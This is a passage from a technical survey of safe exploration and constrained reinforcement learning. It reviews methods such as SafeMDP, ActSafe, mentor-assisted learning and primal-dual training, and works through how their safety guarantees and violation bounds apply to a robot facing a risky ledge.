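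Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the return condition can be met, so an efficient general method would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient solution. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3SAT in the agent's way home. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "X or Y or not Z". In the constructed environment, the way home has one stage per clause, and each stage has one state for each of the clause's three terms. The agent can move on from a state only if that state's term is true. The belief gives every combination of true and false the same probability, so the agent has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Even checking a simple policy, in which the agent goes out and waits to be recalled, requires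 solving the puzzle.

Their way around this is a stricter condition that is easy to compute. Write P for the uncertain transition probabilities and p for their averages under the belief. For each action they define a penalty

σ(s, a) = Σₛ′ E[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ],

which is zero if the agent is certain of the probabilities and negative otherwise. Their Theorem 2 assumes that a policy's total reward lies between 0 and 1 in every environment in the belief, as a chance of return does. The policy's average reward under the belief is then at least its reward in the averaged environment with σ added at every step.

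For the slope, σ is −0.5. If v is the lower bound on the chance of getting up by repeated attempts, then v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5v, so v is 0. The true chance is 0.5, and the averaged map alone gave 1. The bound therefore puts the chance of failure at 1, twice its true value. Moldovan and Abbeel found that the bound also overestimated failure by a factor of two in their grid examples.

The planning then splits into two standard problems, both of which linear programming can solve. The agent first finds the return policy with the best bound, then the most informative outbound policy that keeps the bound at or above r.

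They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down steep slopes but not back up. They measured how much it learned by the drop in its height map's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

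The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. In a continuing task, a trapped agent gathers hardly any more useful data, so some caution speeds up learning. If the environment had reset between episodes, the rover would have been out of the crater in the next one. A rover that planned on the averaged map, with a nominal 98% chance of return, did as badly as the unconstrained one.

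The 98% applies to each plan separately. The agent makes a new plan after every step and treats its current position as the new home, so the risk can build up as it does over repeated episodes. The rover also knew a lot at the start, since it knew exactly how the heights determine which moves succeed and had only the heights left to learn.

### A safe seed and a smooth safety function

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes that danger changes gradually from state to state. The transitions are deterministic and known in advance, but the safety function r(s) is unknown, and it must be at least a threshold h in every state the agent visits. The paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a safe seed, a set of states already known to be safe and connected by safe paths.

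The agent takes noisy measurements of r as it moves. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function at new points from measurements nearby, turns them into a lower bound l(s) for each state. If r can change by at most L per unit of distance d, a new state s is safe whenever some state s′ in the known set satisfies

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

Suppose a floor needs a grip of at least 0.5, grip changes by at most 0.1 per metre, and the robot has established that its own cell has a grip of at least 0.8. The robot can then infer that every cell within three metres has enough grip, without having stood on any of them. Before entering one, it checks that it can reach the cell from cells already known to be safe and return through safe cells. It then takes a measurement at the most uncertain of the places where a good result could enlarge the safe set, and repeats the process.

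Their Theorem 1 assumes the safe seed, the limit L, bounded measurement noise and a known bound on how irregular r is. (The technical form is a bounded norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a class of functions whose smoothness the designer sets by choosing a kernel.) With probability at least 1 − α, the agent then never enters an unsafe state. It also finds everything it can safely reach, up to an accuracy ε, within t measurements, where t is the smallest number with

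t / (βₜ Iₜ) ≥ C · R / ε².

Here R is the number of safely reachable states, Iₜ is the most information that t measurements can give about r, βₜ sets the width of the error bands, and C depends on the noise. Halving ε takes at least four times as many measurements.

In a simulation on a 120-by-70-metre patch of Mars, SafeMDP covered over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. A version that didn't check whether it could return safely soon got stuck. Turchetta and colleagues set β, which scales the error bands, to 2 in these tests to show that less conservative values can work. For 95% confidence, the theorem's formula would require bands more than 300 times as wide, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment, though the results are still evidence for the method.

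Bıyık and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. Transitions are still deterministic, and similar actions in similar states have similar results, with known limits L_s and L_a on how fast the result can change. If action a′ in state s′ led to s″, then action a in state s must lead to somewhere within

L_s · d(s, s′) + L_a · d(a, a′)

of s″. Each observation gives such a region, and the true result lies in the overlap of them all. The agent takes an untried action only if the whole overlap lies in the set from which it knows how to return to the seed. This guarantee has no confidence error, because without randomness there is no unlucky data. Setting the limits too high only makes the agent slower to explore, but setting them too low can make the guarantee false.

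Neither method would help much on the ledge, because the robot's steps all look alike until it falls. The rover, by contrast, can detect a slope getting steeper before it becomes dangerous. If engineers can find something that varies smoothly and predicts falls, such as how far the robot sways, the robot could learn from near misses instead. They would still need evidence that sway predicts falls.

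### Practising somewhere safe

In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) consider environments with unknown random transitions. Their motivating example is a tightrope walker who practises on a wire a few feet off the ground. The robot's equivalent would be a strip painted on the ground floor, with the same width and surface as the ledge. Stepping off the strip corresponds to falling off the ledge.

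The designer supplies these analogies in advance. An analogy between two state-action pairs specifies which next states correspond and gives a bound Δ on the total difference between the corresponding transition probabilities. The agent can use counts from the strip to estimate transition probabilities on the ledge, after widening the intervals by Δ.

Their algorithm takes an action only if every possible next state lies in its current safe set. It enlarges this set by practising on analogous actions until it can show that a new action and the whole journey back are safe. The theorem relies on five assumptions:

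- The agent starts in a known safe set, within which it can travel freely.
- It can also travel freely within the full set of states and actions from which a certain, safe return exists.
- Within any such region, some policy takes the agent to any chosen state within a known order of steps, H, with probability at least 1/2.
- The agent knows p_min.
- For every action it might need to add, each unfamiliar step on the way back has an analogue in the current safe set with Δ at most p_min/4.

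With probability at least 1 − α, the agent then never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The number of steps on which its expected future reward is more than ε below that of the best safe policy is at most of order

H · m · S · A · ln(1/α) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount, and m is the number of visits the agent records for each state-action pair. (H here also has to cover the time over which discounted rewards matter.)

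The last assumption ensures that enough practice on the strip will reveal any danger on the ledge. If a fall is possible on the ledge, its probability there is at least p_min, so its counterpart on the strip has a probability of at least three quarters of p_min. But if p_min is 0.00001, the designer has to guarantee that the transition probabilities on the strip and the ledge differ by at most 0.0000025 in total. That guarantee seems unrealistic for two real surfaces, one of which is exposed to wind.

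The data requirement is also severe, since m grows with the number of states divided by p_min². For 100 states and a p_min of 0.00001, that is about a trillion visits to each pair, ignoring constant factors. The test for ruling out an unseen exit required 460,515 visits at the same p_min and 99% confidence. Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not meant to be tight.

Even with a perfect analogy between the strip and the ledge, this agent would never walk the ledge, because its guarantee covers all time and p is above zero there. It would learn from the strip to stay off the ledge.

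In two small simulated environments, the algorithm and the other safe methods never reached an unsafe state. Three standard algorithms, given the same analogies but no safety restriction, entered between 83 and 5,016 unsafe states on average.

### Continuous motion, with resets

A drone or a car has a continuous range of states, so an agent can't count visits to each one. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) models the next state as an unknown function f(s, a) of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise. The task is episodic, and the safe seed is a set of policies that each keep the expected cost of an episode at or below a limit d.

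After each episode, the algorithm updates a set of plausible versions of f. It computes a policy's cost under the worst of them, and adds to the safe set any policy close enough to one whose worst-case cost is sufficiently low. For the next episode, it picks the policy in the safe set that should visit the places where f is most uncertain. This can be a better way to find good policies than maximizing reward alone, because the best policy may lie outside the seed, and the agent has to learn about the boundary before it can add policies beyond it.

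Theorem 4.8 assumes the seed, the Gaussian noise, continuous policies, limits on how fast f and the cost can change, and a known bound on the irregularity of f. With probability at least 1 − α, every episode's policy then has an expected cost of at most d. After n episodes, the agent also has a policy within ε of the best one it could find in H enlargements of the safe set, provided that

n / (Iₙ βₙ⁴) ≥ constant × (H + 1) T⁶ / ε².

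Doubling T, the number of steps in an episode, takes at least 2⁶ = 64 times as many episodes. For T = 1,000, T⁶ is 10¹⁸.

The guarantee limits only the expected cost of each episode, so the risk still adds up over training. The reset also means the agent never has to be able to get back by its own actions.

On two simple simulated control tasks, ActSafe avoided unsafe behaviour throughout ten episodes of exploration, whereas a version that ignored the uncertainty in its model did not. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used neural networks and first let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. They liken this to collecting data under supervision. On a real robot, somebody would have to make those steps safe by other means.

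Computing the worst case over all plausible versions of f is generally intractable, so practical algorithms approximate it, and the guarantee no longer strictly applies. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw M random versions of f from the prior model, require a policy to be safe under all of them, and tighten the cost limit to allow for an error of ζ. If M is large enough, at least one version is probably within ζ of the true f everywhere.

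The required number is

M ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − q), with q = exp(−D(B²/2 + φ(ζ))).

D is the number of state variables, B limits how far the truth can be from the prior model, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. This is the zero-failure formula again, with q as a lower bound on the chance that a single draw is close enough. With B = 2, φ(ζ) = 3 and α = 5%, two state variables need about 66,000 draws and four need about 1.5 billion.

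The distance ζ must also be tiny for long episodes, because the tightening grows with T². Suppose T is 1,000, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, there are four state variables, and each step has a cost of at most 1. With a limit of 0.05, ζ must be below 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ even if the starting policy has zero cost.

Their theorems show that, with probability at least 1 − 2α, every episode has an expected cost of at most d. They assume that the noise is Gaussian, the irregularity bound holds, and some starting policy is safe for all initially plausible versions of f. Under further smoothness conditions, learning stops within n episodes, where n is the smallest number satisfying n ≥ constant × Iₙₜ³/ε² and Iₙₜ is the most information available from all nT steps. The final policy is then within ε of the best one that the agent could reach through a continuous series of policies that are safe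 by some margin. The agent cannot reach a better policy if an unsafe region separates it from those policies.

Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer draws are enough in practice. They also prepared a neural-network version with recorded trajectories and tested it on a real remote-controlled car. The car stayed within its cost limit in all three training runs while it learned to drive around a pile of tyres. They acknowledge that their episodic setting requires manual resets, which are difficult to provide.

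### Continuous motion, without resets

An agent that nobody can reset must always have a way back. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for maintaining one when the agent knows how it moves but not where the obstacles are. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) covers the opposite case, where the agent knows the constraints but not how it moves.

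The agent starts in an invariant safe set, with a policy that keeps it there under every plausible version of f. For each excursion, it makes a plan that stays within the constraints and returns to the safe set under every plausible version, whatever noise occurs. Among such plans, it looks for one that leads to an uncertain place under at least one plausible version.

The agent may not reach that place, since it doesn't know how it moves, but it learns something either way. If it arrives close to where it expected, it can measure there. If it ends up far off, its model must have been wrong somewhere along the route, and the measurements it took on the way reveal the error. This argument relies on a limit on how fast small errors in motion can grow, so noise and negligible model errors alone can't cause a large deviation.

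Theorem 1 assumes the known safe set, the ability to steer anywhere within it in a limited time, bounded noise, a known bound on the irregularity of f, and limits on how fast f and its uncertainty change. With probability at least 1 − α, the agent satisfies the constraints at all times. It also finishes exploring after at most n plans, where n is the largest number with

n / (βₙ Iₙ) ≤ C₁ / ε_c².

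Here ε_c is the accuracy with which it measures the dynamics. Each plan lasts a fixed number of steps, so the total exploration time is also bounded. The result covers every safe policy that keeps a margin ε from the constraints and that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

An agent with one task doesn't need to learn everything it can learn safely. A second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore stops exploring when the highest reward that any plausible version of f would allow is close to the reward it can already guarantee. While exploring, the agent can go from one uncertain place to the next without returning to the safe set in between, as long as it keeps a safe return available. Under the additional assumption that the agent already knows its motion fairly accurately inside the safe set, Theorem 2 guarantees a final policy whose reward is within a fixed multiple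 of ε of the best.

Safety for all time is possible here because the noise can never exceed a known limit, unlike the Gaussian noise that As and colleagues allow. The noise also restricts what the agent can learn, since ε can't be smaller than a certain multiple of that limit.

### Asking someone who knows

Agent foundations, the theory of idealised rational agents, studies traps in much more general environments, where the agent is given no safe seed or smoothness limit. A common goal in this field is asymptotic optimality, which means that the agent's expected future reward approaches that of the best policy available from its current situation.

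*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2021) shows that an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The result requires an assumption about the true environment, roughly that it never becomes so good that no improvement is possible. However long an action has looked useless or harmful, some computable environment fits the record so far and will reward that action from now on. The agent therefore has to keep trying everything, and if something it keeps trying can destroy it, eventually it will.

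The robot that halved its probability of taking the ledge after each run could survive because it made only two ledge runs on average. An asymptotically optimal agent can't reduce its exploration that quickly. Being destroyed doesn't count against its optimality, because all policies earn the same in a trap, so whichever policy it follows there is as good as any other.

Cohen and his co-authors propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, and defers more often when it expects to learn more. They prove only that its performance approaches the mentor's, which is weaker than optimality but doesn't require trying everything.

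In Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent can hand over individual actions to an advisor. Kosoy assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and possible environments, and that the advisor never makes an irreversible mistake and takes the best action with at least some minimum probability. Under these assumptions, the agent's loss compared with the best policy, as a share of total reward, goes to zero as its discount factor approaches 1. This holds for a single run without resets, in environments with traps.

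An advisor would solve the problem of the unmarked door. Suppose that when going through the door is best, the advisor does so with probability at least 10% at each step it controls. The robot gives the advisor control for 29 steps. If the door leads to the workshop, the chance that the advisor never goes through it is at most 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. So if the advisor stays in the corridor for all 29 steps, the robot can conclude with 95% confidence that it should stay there too. This is another zero-failure test, but here a "failure" means that the advisor enters the workshop, and nobody has to risk falling down the shaft.

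In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell study how often an agent must ask a mentor for help to avoid catastrophe. They treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it altogether. The agent can ask a limited number of times and can apply the answers to similar situations. They prove that in general any algorithm either asks in a constant share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, both the share of rounds in which the agent asks and its loss compared with the mentor go to zero over time.

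*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell, 2025) extends this to MDPs. Under similar learnability assumptions, the total loss and the number of questions the agent asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even if some transitions are irreversible. The agent gradually becomes self-sufficient without a reset.

These statements describe long-run rates, so they don't by themselves give a violation probability for the next 1,000 steps. They also rely on the mentor being as safe as the certifier wants the agent to be. If the mentor's own record is the only evidence of that, the mentor, rather than the robot, has to walk the 58,400 steps.

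## Training a policy under a safety constraint

An agent that has safely learned about its environment still needs a policy that performs the agent's task and meets the safety constraint. A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate from runs whether a policy meets the constraint, while training keeps changing the policy.

### Finding the right bonus for safety

A simple approach is to add a bonus to the agent's reward for every step it spends in the safe set. The agent takes too many risks if the bonus is too small, and may neglect its task to stay safe if the bonus is too large. Designers have to tune the bonus by hand because, as Paternain and colleagues point out, it has no straightforward relation to the resulting probability of safety. Their primal-dual method adjusts the bonus automatically.

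Write V for a policy's expected total reward and Uᵢ for its average safety with respect to hazard i. Let cᵢ be the level of Uᵢ that Theorem 1 or 2 requires. The method gives each hazard a weight λᵢ and combines everything into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

L = V + Σᵢ λᵢ(Uᵢ − cᵢ).

Training alternates between two steps. First, the designer fixes the weights and trains the policy to make L as large as possible. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the agent earns a bonus proportional to λᵢ for each step on which it avoids hazard i. Then the designer measures Uᵢ and updates each weight:

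λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η(Uᵢ − cᵢ)),

where η is a small step size. While the policy violates a constraint, Uᵢ is below cᵢ and the weight rises, so safety pays more in the next round. When the policy meets the constraint with room to spare, the weight falls, but never below zero.

Training a new policy to completion for every change in the weights would take too much computation. The practical version therefore simulates one run, adjusts the policy slightly, adjusts the weights by less, and repeats. (The paper's listing of this version has a plus sign in the weight update, which would cut the bonus whenever the agent was unsafe. The listing of the slower version has the correct minus sign.)

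### Whether suitable weights exist

For any weights, the maximum of L is at least the reward of the best safe policy, because that policy's safety terms are zero or positive. The designer wants the weights that minimize this maximum. The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the reward of the best safe policy. If the gap were above zero, no bonus could make the agent's problem equivalent to the constrained one.

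By Theorem 3 of Paternain and colleagues, the gap is zero if the reward is bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). In the robot's building, taking the long route is such a policy.

The proof relies on mixing policies. For any two policies, there is a third whose discounted visits to each state and action are a weighted average of theirs, so its reward and average safety are also weighted averages of theirs. If we plot reward against safety, the points that policies can reach therefore form a convex region, one without dents. Maximising L is equivalent to sliding a straight line, whose slope depends on the weight in L, until it just touches the region. If the region had dents, the line would never touch some of the best policies, whatever its slope.

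This result allows any policy at all, whereas a real agent chooses from the policies that its neural network can represent. Suppose the network can match any policy to within ε in every state, where ε is the total difference in action probabilities. Theorem 4 shows that the smallest maximum of L then falls by at most

(B + Σᵢ λᵢ) · ε/(1 − γ),

where B bounds the reward and the λᵢ are the best weights for a slightly stricter version of the problem. With γ = 0.999, the bound is a thousand times ε before the other factor comes in, so a claim about a long period needs a very flexible network.

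Theorem 5 bounds the number of weight updates needed to bring the maximum of L close to its smallest value. It assumes that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed error of the true maximum in every round, which is hard to check for a neural network. It also does not establish whether the policy from the last round is safe.

### Why the last policy may break the constraint

The robot in the earlier example earns one unit more on a ledge run than on the long route. If every step after a fall counts as unsafe, the ledge's average risk per step is about 0.5%, which is a hundred times the limit, so the best policy takes the ledge in one run out of a hundred.

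No weight guarantees that the agent chooses that policy. If λ is below 200, the bonus is too small to outweigh the extra unit of reward, so the agent always takes the ledge, and if λ is above 200, it never does. At exactly 200, the two routes and every mixture of them are tied.

The method therefore keeps switching between the two routes. A round on the ledge raises the weight 99 times as much as a round on the long route lowers it, so in the long run about one round in a hundred produces a robot that always takes the ledge. The average risk over all rounds matches the limit, but training may stop on a policy whose average risk is a hundred times the limit. This robot would still meet the 5% claim, but on a ledge ten times as slippery it would fall in 9.5% of runs and violate the claim.

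Theorems 1 and 2 guarantee safety for policies that satisfy the constraint. The primal-dual method searches for such a policy and may run many others before it finishes, so the certifier has to test the final policy.

### Five obstacles

To test the method, Paternain and colleagues trained a simulated agent to cross a square of 10 by 10 units to a goal near one corner. The square contained five obstacles, each with its own constraint and a required safety level of 0.999. The discount factor was γ = 0.95, and the reward at each step was minus the squared distance to the goal. They trained the policy for 40,000 iterations and evaluated it 500 times after every 4,000 iterations.

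The mean safety for all five obstacles reached the required level after about 10,000 iterations, and the results varied less after that. The final policy was somewhat safer than required. The weights settled at values from 1.128, for a round obstacle in the middle that was easy to avoid, to 2.835, for a rectangular one close to the goal. A weight therefore measures how much a constraint reduces the agent's reward. Retraining with one obstacle removed at a time improved the reward most when the removed obstacle was the one with the highest weight.

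When every obstacle had a fixed weight of 1.128, the agent never reached the required safety. A fixed weight of 2.835 was enough to reach it, but the agent earned less reward than with the adjustable weights. Someone tuning the bonus by hand would have had to find five different weights, with no reason to expect the values the adjustable weights reached.

This is good evidence that the method finds a sensible balance, but weak evidence that the policy is 99.9% safe. If each of the 500 evaluations is a single run, 500 runs without a collision would show with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 0.6%, and the limit is 0.1%. The zero-failure test would need 2,995 runs without a collision, although the same runs would cover all five obstacles.

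It is also unclear what 0.999 refers to. If it is the required discounted average safety, the policy may have a discounted average risk of up to 0.1%. With γ = 0.95, step t has a weight of 0.05 × 0.95^t, so Lemma 1 bounds the chance of a collision by step t at 0.02/0.95^t. This bound is 2% at the start, 5.6% by step 20 and 99% by step 76. After that it exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

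Repeated evaluation also raises the chance of certifying an unsafe policy. The experiment had ten evaluation points, and a designer might stop at the first one where the policy looks safe enough. If ten unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing a test, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The certifier should freeze the chosen policy and test it on new runs, or divide the confidence error α among the ten tests.

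### Training on whole-run safety directly

The average constraint is a substitute for a constraint on the probability that a whole run is safe. In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) give what they believe is the first explicit formula for how this probability changes with the policy.

We can derive it from the probability of one particular run. This is a product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the transitions. If the designer changes the policy's parameters θ, only the policy's factors change, and the relative change in a product is the sum of the relative changes in its factors. Adding up over all safe runs gives

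∇P(the run is safe) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ, and G is 1 if every step of the run is safe and 0 otherwise. The transition probabilities affect which runs occur, but their formula does not appear in the expression, so the designer can estimate it by averaging over sampled runs.

When failures are rare, the estimate is very noisy. Suppose the robot chooses the ledge with probability q at the start of each run. Its chance of a safe run is 1 − 0.00995q, so the true derivative with respect to q is −0.00995. At q = 1/2, a safe run on the ledge contributes +2 to the average, a run on the long route contributes −2, and a run with a fall contributes 0. The standard error shrinks to the size of the derivative only after about 40,000 runs.

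Subtracting 1 from G reduces the number of runs needed for the same precision from 40,000 to about 200. The expected value doesn't change, because the sum of the log-derivatives averages zero, but safe runs now contribute nothing and each fall contributes −2. Half of the 200 runs are on the ledge, and the expected number of falls is one. It seems unlikely that any method could learn much about the danger with fewer, unless it can also learn from near misses.

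The second version of the formula by Chen and colleagues replaces the future part of G with an estimate of the chance of staying safe. In their navigation experiment, this estimate depended on the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the agent could learn that it had come too close even when it hit nothing. They prove that the replacement reduces variance for a simplified expression without the log-derivatives, but describe the reduction for the full formula as an intuition. Over five training runs of 250,000 episodes each, the second version converged faster and varied less.

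The formula was combined with the primal-dual method and tested on a simulated lunar lander, whose speed had to stay below 0.9 throughout each run, and on two navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark. The table shows the average safety rate of the trained policies. The required level in the lander task was 95%.

| Training method | Lunar lander | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% | 80.6% | 79.9% |
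| Average constraint | 89.0% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Whole-run constraint, second version | 95.3% | 94.3% | 99.1% |

The whole-run constraint also gave more reward than the average constraint in both Safety Gym tasks, with an average return of 14.6 compared with 7.9 in CarGoal1. The comparison doesn't show that the average constraint is unsafe in principle, because a policy that met the limit in Theorem 1 would have been at least 95% safe on the lander. The training therefore either used a looser limit or failed to meet it. Failure is quite possible, because with 1,000 steps the limit allows an average risk of only 0.005% per step, which a noisy learning algorithm can easily exceed.

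The lander figures are averages over ten training runs, each of which produced a different policy that was evaluated 200 times. To certify one of these policies as 95% safe with 95% confidence, a certifier could accept at most four unsafe evaluations out of 200, so the policy would have to be safe in at least 98% of them.

Chen and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the whole-run constraint is at most λδT/(T+1), so it may not be zero. The same quantity bounds the reward lost through the average constraint. Their safety theorem assumes that the policy nearly maximises the Lagrangian in every round, but in their experiments they made only one small adjustment per round. Even if this assumption holds, the theorem guarantees a safety of 1 − δ only for the long-run average over all the policies that training produces. With δ = 5%, five of every 100 policies could always fail if the other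 95 were perfectly safe.

An owner can use such an average by picking one of the training policies at random before each run. If training has gone on long enough, the chance of a violation, averaged over the choice of policy, is then about 5%. But the risk under the particular policy drawn could be much higher, so certifying that policy requires a separate test.

### Staying within the limit while learning

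The methods so far let the agent violate the constraint as often as it needs to while it learns. When the agent learns on the real ledge, the harm it does during learning has to be limited. Theorists track two totals over the learning period. The regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the constraint. The constraint violation is the total amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit.

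*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies episodes of T steps in an environment with S states, A actions and unknown transition probabilities. The expected cost of each episode must be at most d. Earlier algorithms kept both the regret and the total violation over K episodes to the order of √K, so the total violation could still grow with K. Liu and colleagues asked whether the agent could avoid violation altogether.

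They show that it can, with high probability, if the designer supplies a baseline policy whose expected cost c₀ is known to be below d. The baseline does the job that a safe seed does in safe exploration. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. It raises the estimated reward of each action that the agent has rarely tried, to encourage exploration. It also raises the estimated cost of such actions, to allow for bad luck in the data.
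3. It runs the baseline policy until the baseline's own raised cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d.
4. From then on, it runs the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most d.

The agent can try an unknown action because the limit applies to an expected cost. A policy that nearly always follows the baseline and very occasionally takes an untried action has an expected cost only slightly above c₀, even if the action is disastrous. The robot with the unmarked door did the same when it opened the door with a probability of 5%. The slack d − c₀ therefore determines how much the agent can explore, and a baseline that only just meets the limit leaves no room for exploration.

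Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − α, every episode's policy has an expected cost of at most d. For large K, the regret is at most of the order of

T³ √(S³AK) / (d − c₀),

ignoring logarithms. Halving the slack doubles this bound.

Not knowing the transition probabilities slows training enormously in practice. Suppose the robot's building has only ten states and two actions, the long route is the baseline, and a fall incurs a cost of 1 at the moment it happens. Then c₀ is 0 and d is 0.05. The algorithm raises the cost of each state-action pair by (1 + TS)√(Z/N), where N is the number of visits to the pair at that step of the episode and Z is a logarithmic term of about 62. The robot takes only the long route for about 10¹⁹ runs, until the sum of these increases over 1,000 steps falls below 0.025, the midpoint between c₀ and d.

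"Zero constraint violation" means that no episode's policy exceeds the limit on expected cost, so falls can still occur. If only the moment of a fall has a cost, this gives a 5% guarantee for each whole episode, but not for the whole learning period.

Liu and colleagues also give a primal-dual algorithm for a designer who knows that a policy with cost c₀ exists but doesn't know the policy. In episode k, the algorithm tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√k, so the weight on the constraint rises faster early on. The regret is of the same order as before, and the total violation stays below a constant regardless of the number of episodes. For the ten-state building, that constant exceeds 10²⁰ even without its logarithmic factor, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest there.

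### A baseline built from single actions

A more recent method directly limits the probability of a violation. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*, consider episodes that end when the agent reaches a goal, and require the probability of entering an unsafe state before then to be at most δ. They write this probability as an expected sum of one-step risks that stops at the first violation, so each failed run counts once.

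They also show how to build a baseline policy from local knowledge. Suppose no episode lasts longer than T steps, and for every state next to danger the designer knows an action that leads to an unsafe state with probability at most h, where h ≤ δ/T. The baseline takes this action with probability

q ≥ (1 − δ/T) / (1 − h)

and otherwise picks another action at random. Even if every other action were certain to cause a violation, the risk at each step would be at most qh + (1 − q), which is at most δ/T. Over T steps, the risk is at most δ. For the 5% claim over 1,000 steps, a robot with a perfectly safe action could afford a random one about once in 20,000 steps.

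The assumption that the agent always reaches the goal in finite time does not imply the bound on T that Mazumdar and colleagues derive from it. For example, an agent that reaches the goal with probability 1/2 at each step always gets there eventually, but its episodes have no maximum length. A designer can ensure a maximum by stopping every episode at a fixed time, provided that stopping is safe.

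At the start of each episode, the algorithm computes a policy from intervals around the estimated transition probabilities, with an extra safety margin for uncertainty. If no policy passes the safety test, it runs the baseline. With probability at least 1 − 2α, the chosen policy meets the limit. The intervals use the empirical Bernstein bound, which suits rare events. For the ten-state building, a rough calculation suggests that the long route would pass its own test after about half a million runs. This is slow, but far fewer than the 10¹⁹ runs for OptPess-LP, partly because OptPess-LP counts visits separately for each step of the episode and adds a much larger margin for accumulated errors.

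The basic version has regret of order S√(AT³K)/(δ − δ₀), where δ₀ is the baseline's risk. Its policies also tend to change abruptly between episodes, because the solution of a linear program lies at a corner of the allowed region, and a small change in the estimates can move it to a different corner. A second version adds an entropy term, which rewards spreading visits over many states and actions. This makes the policies change smoothly, and in a test with five states the reward lost per episode fluctuated much less.

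According to the paper's Theorem 13, the second version's regret no longer depends on the slack δ − δ₀. This is hard to believe when the slack is tiny and no policy is safer than the baseline. In that case, the algorithm has to run the baseline until its margin of uncertainty is smaller than the slack, and it can lose reward in each of those episodes. Perhaps the bound holds only once some policy has passed the test.

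### When good episodes cancel bad ones

Published violation bounds can measure quite different things. Let Cₖ be the expected cost of the policy in episode k. For their bound on total violation, Liu and colleagues add up the differences from the limit first and then replace a negative total with zero:

max(0, Σₖ (Cₖ − d)).

A stricter measure ignores every episode that stays within the limit:

Σₖ max(0, Cₖ − d).

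The switching robot shows how much the two measures can differ. Counting every step after a fall, the ledge policy has an expected cost of about 5, and the limit is 0.05. In 100 rounds, one ledge policy exceeds the limit by 4.95, and 99 long-route policies fall below it by 0.05 each, for a total of 4.95. The first measure lets the shortfalls cancel the excess, so it is zero. The second counts only the excess, so it is 4.95. A primal-dual method can therefore score perfectly on the first measure while switching between unsafe and overcautious policies forever.

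The first measure is reasonable for an owner who only wants to limit the total number of falls during training. A hundred episodes that each carry a 5% risk of a fall lead to five falls on average, and so do 95 safe episodes and five in which a fall is certain. The measure is wrong for anyone who has to certify a single policy, because a safe policy last week doesn't protect the people near the robot this week. A certifier should therefore ask for a bound on every policy, such as the one in Theorem 3.1, or for the stricter total. But even when the stricter total is small, a certifier can't tell from it which policies were unsafe.

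### A limit on the long-run average

A continuing task has no episodes over which to add up the cost, so researchers often limit the long-run average cost per step. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) studies how an agent can learn under such a limit in a single run without resets.

The first algorithm is for ergodic environments, which here means that under every policy the agent keeps returning to every state. It cuts the run into long blocks and uses one policy in each. When it measures a policy's cost, it ignores the start of the block, because the agent's state there still depends on the previous policy. Waiting for that dependence to fade takes the place of a reset. The algorithm then makes a primal-dual update to the policy and the weight on the constraint, using a slightly tightened limit.

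The designer must know the mixing time of the slowest policy and the hitting time, which is 1 divided by the smallest share of time the agent spends in any state under any policy. The designer must also know the cost of some policy that stays strictly below the limit, but doesn't need to know the policy itself.

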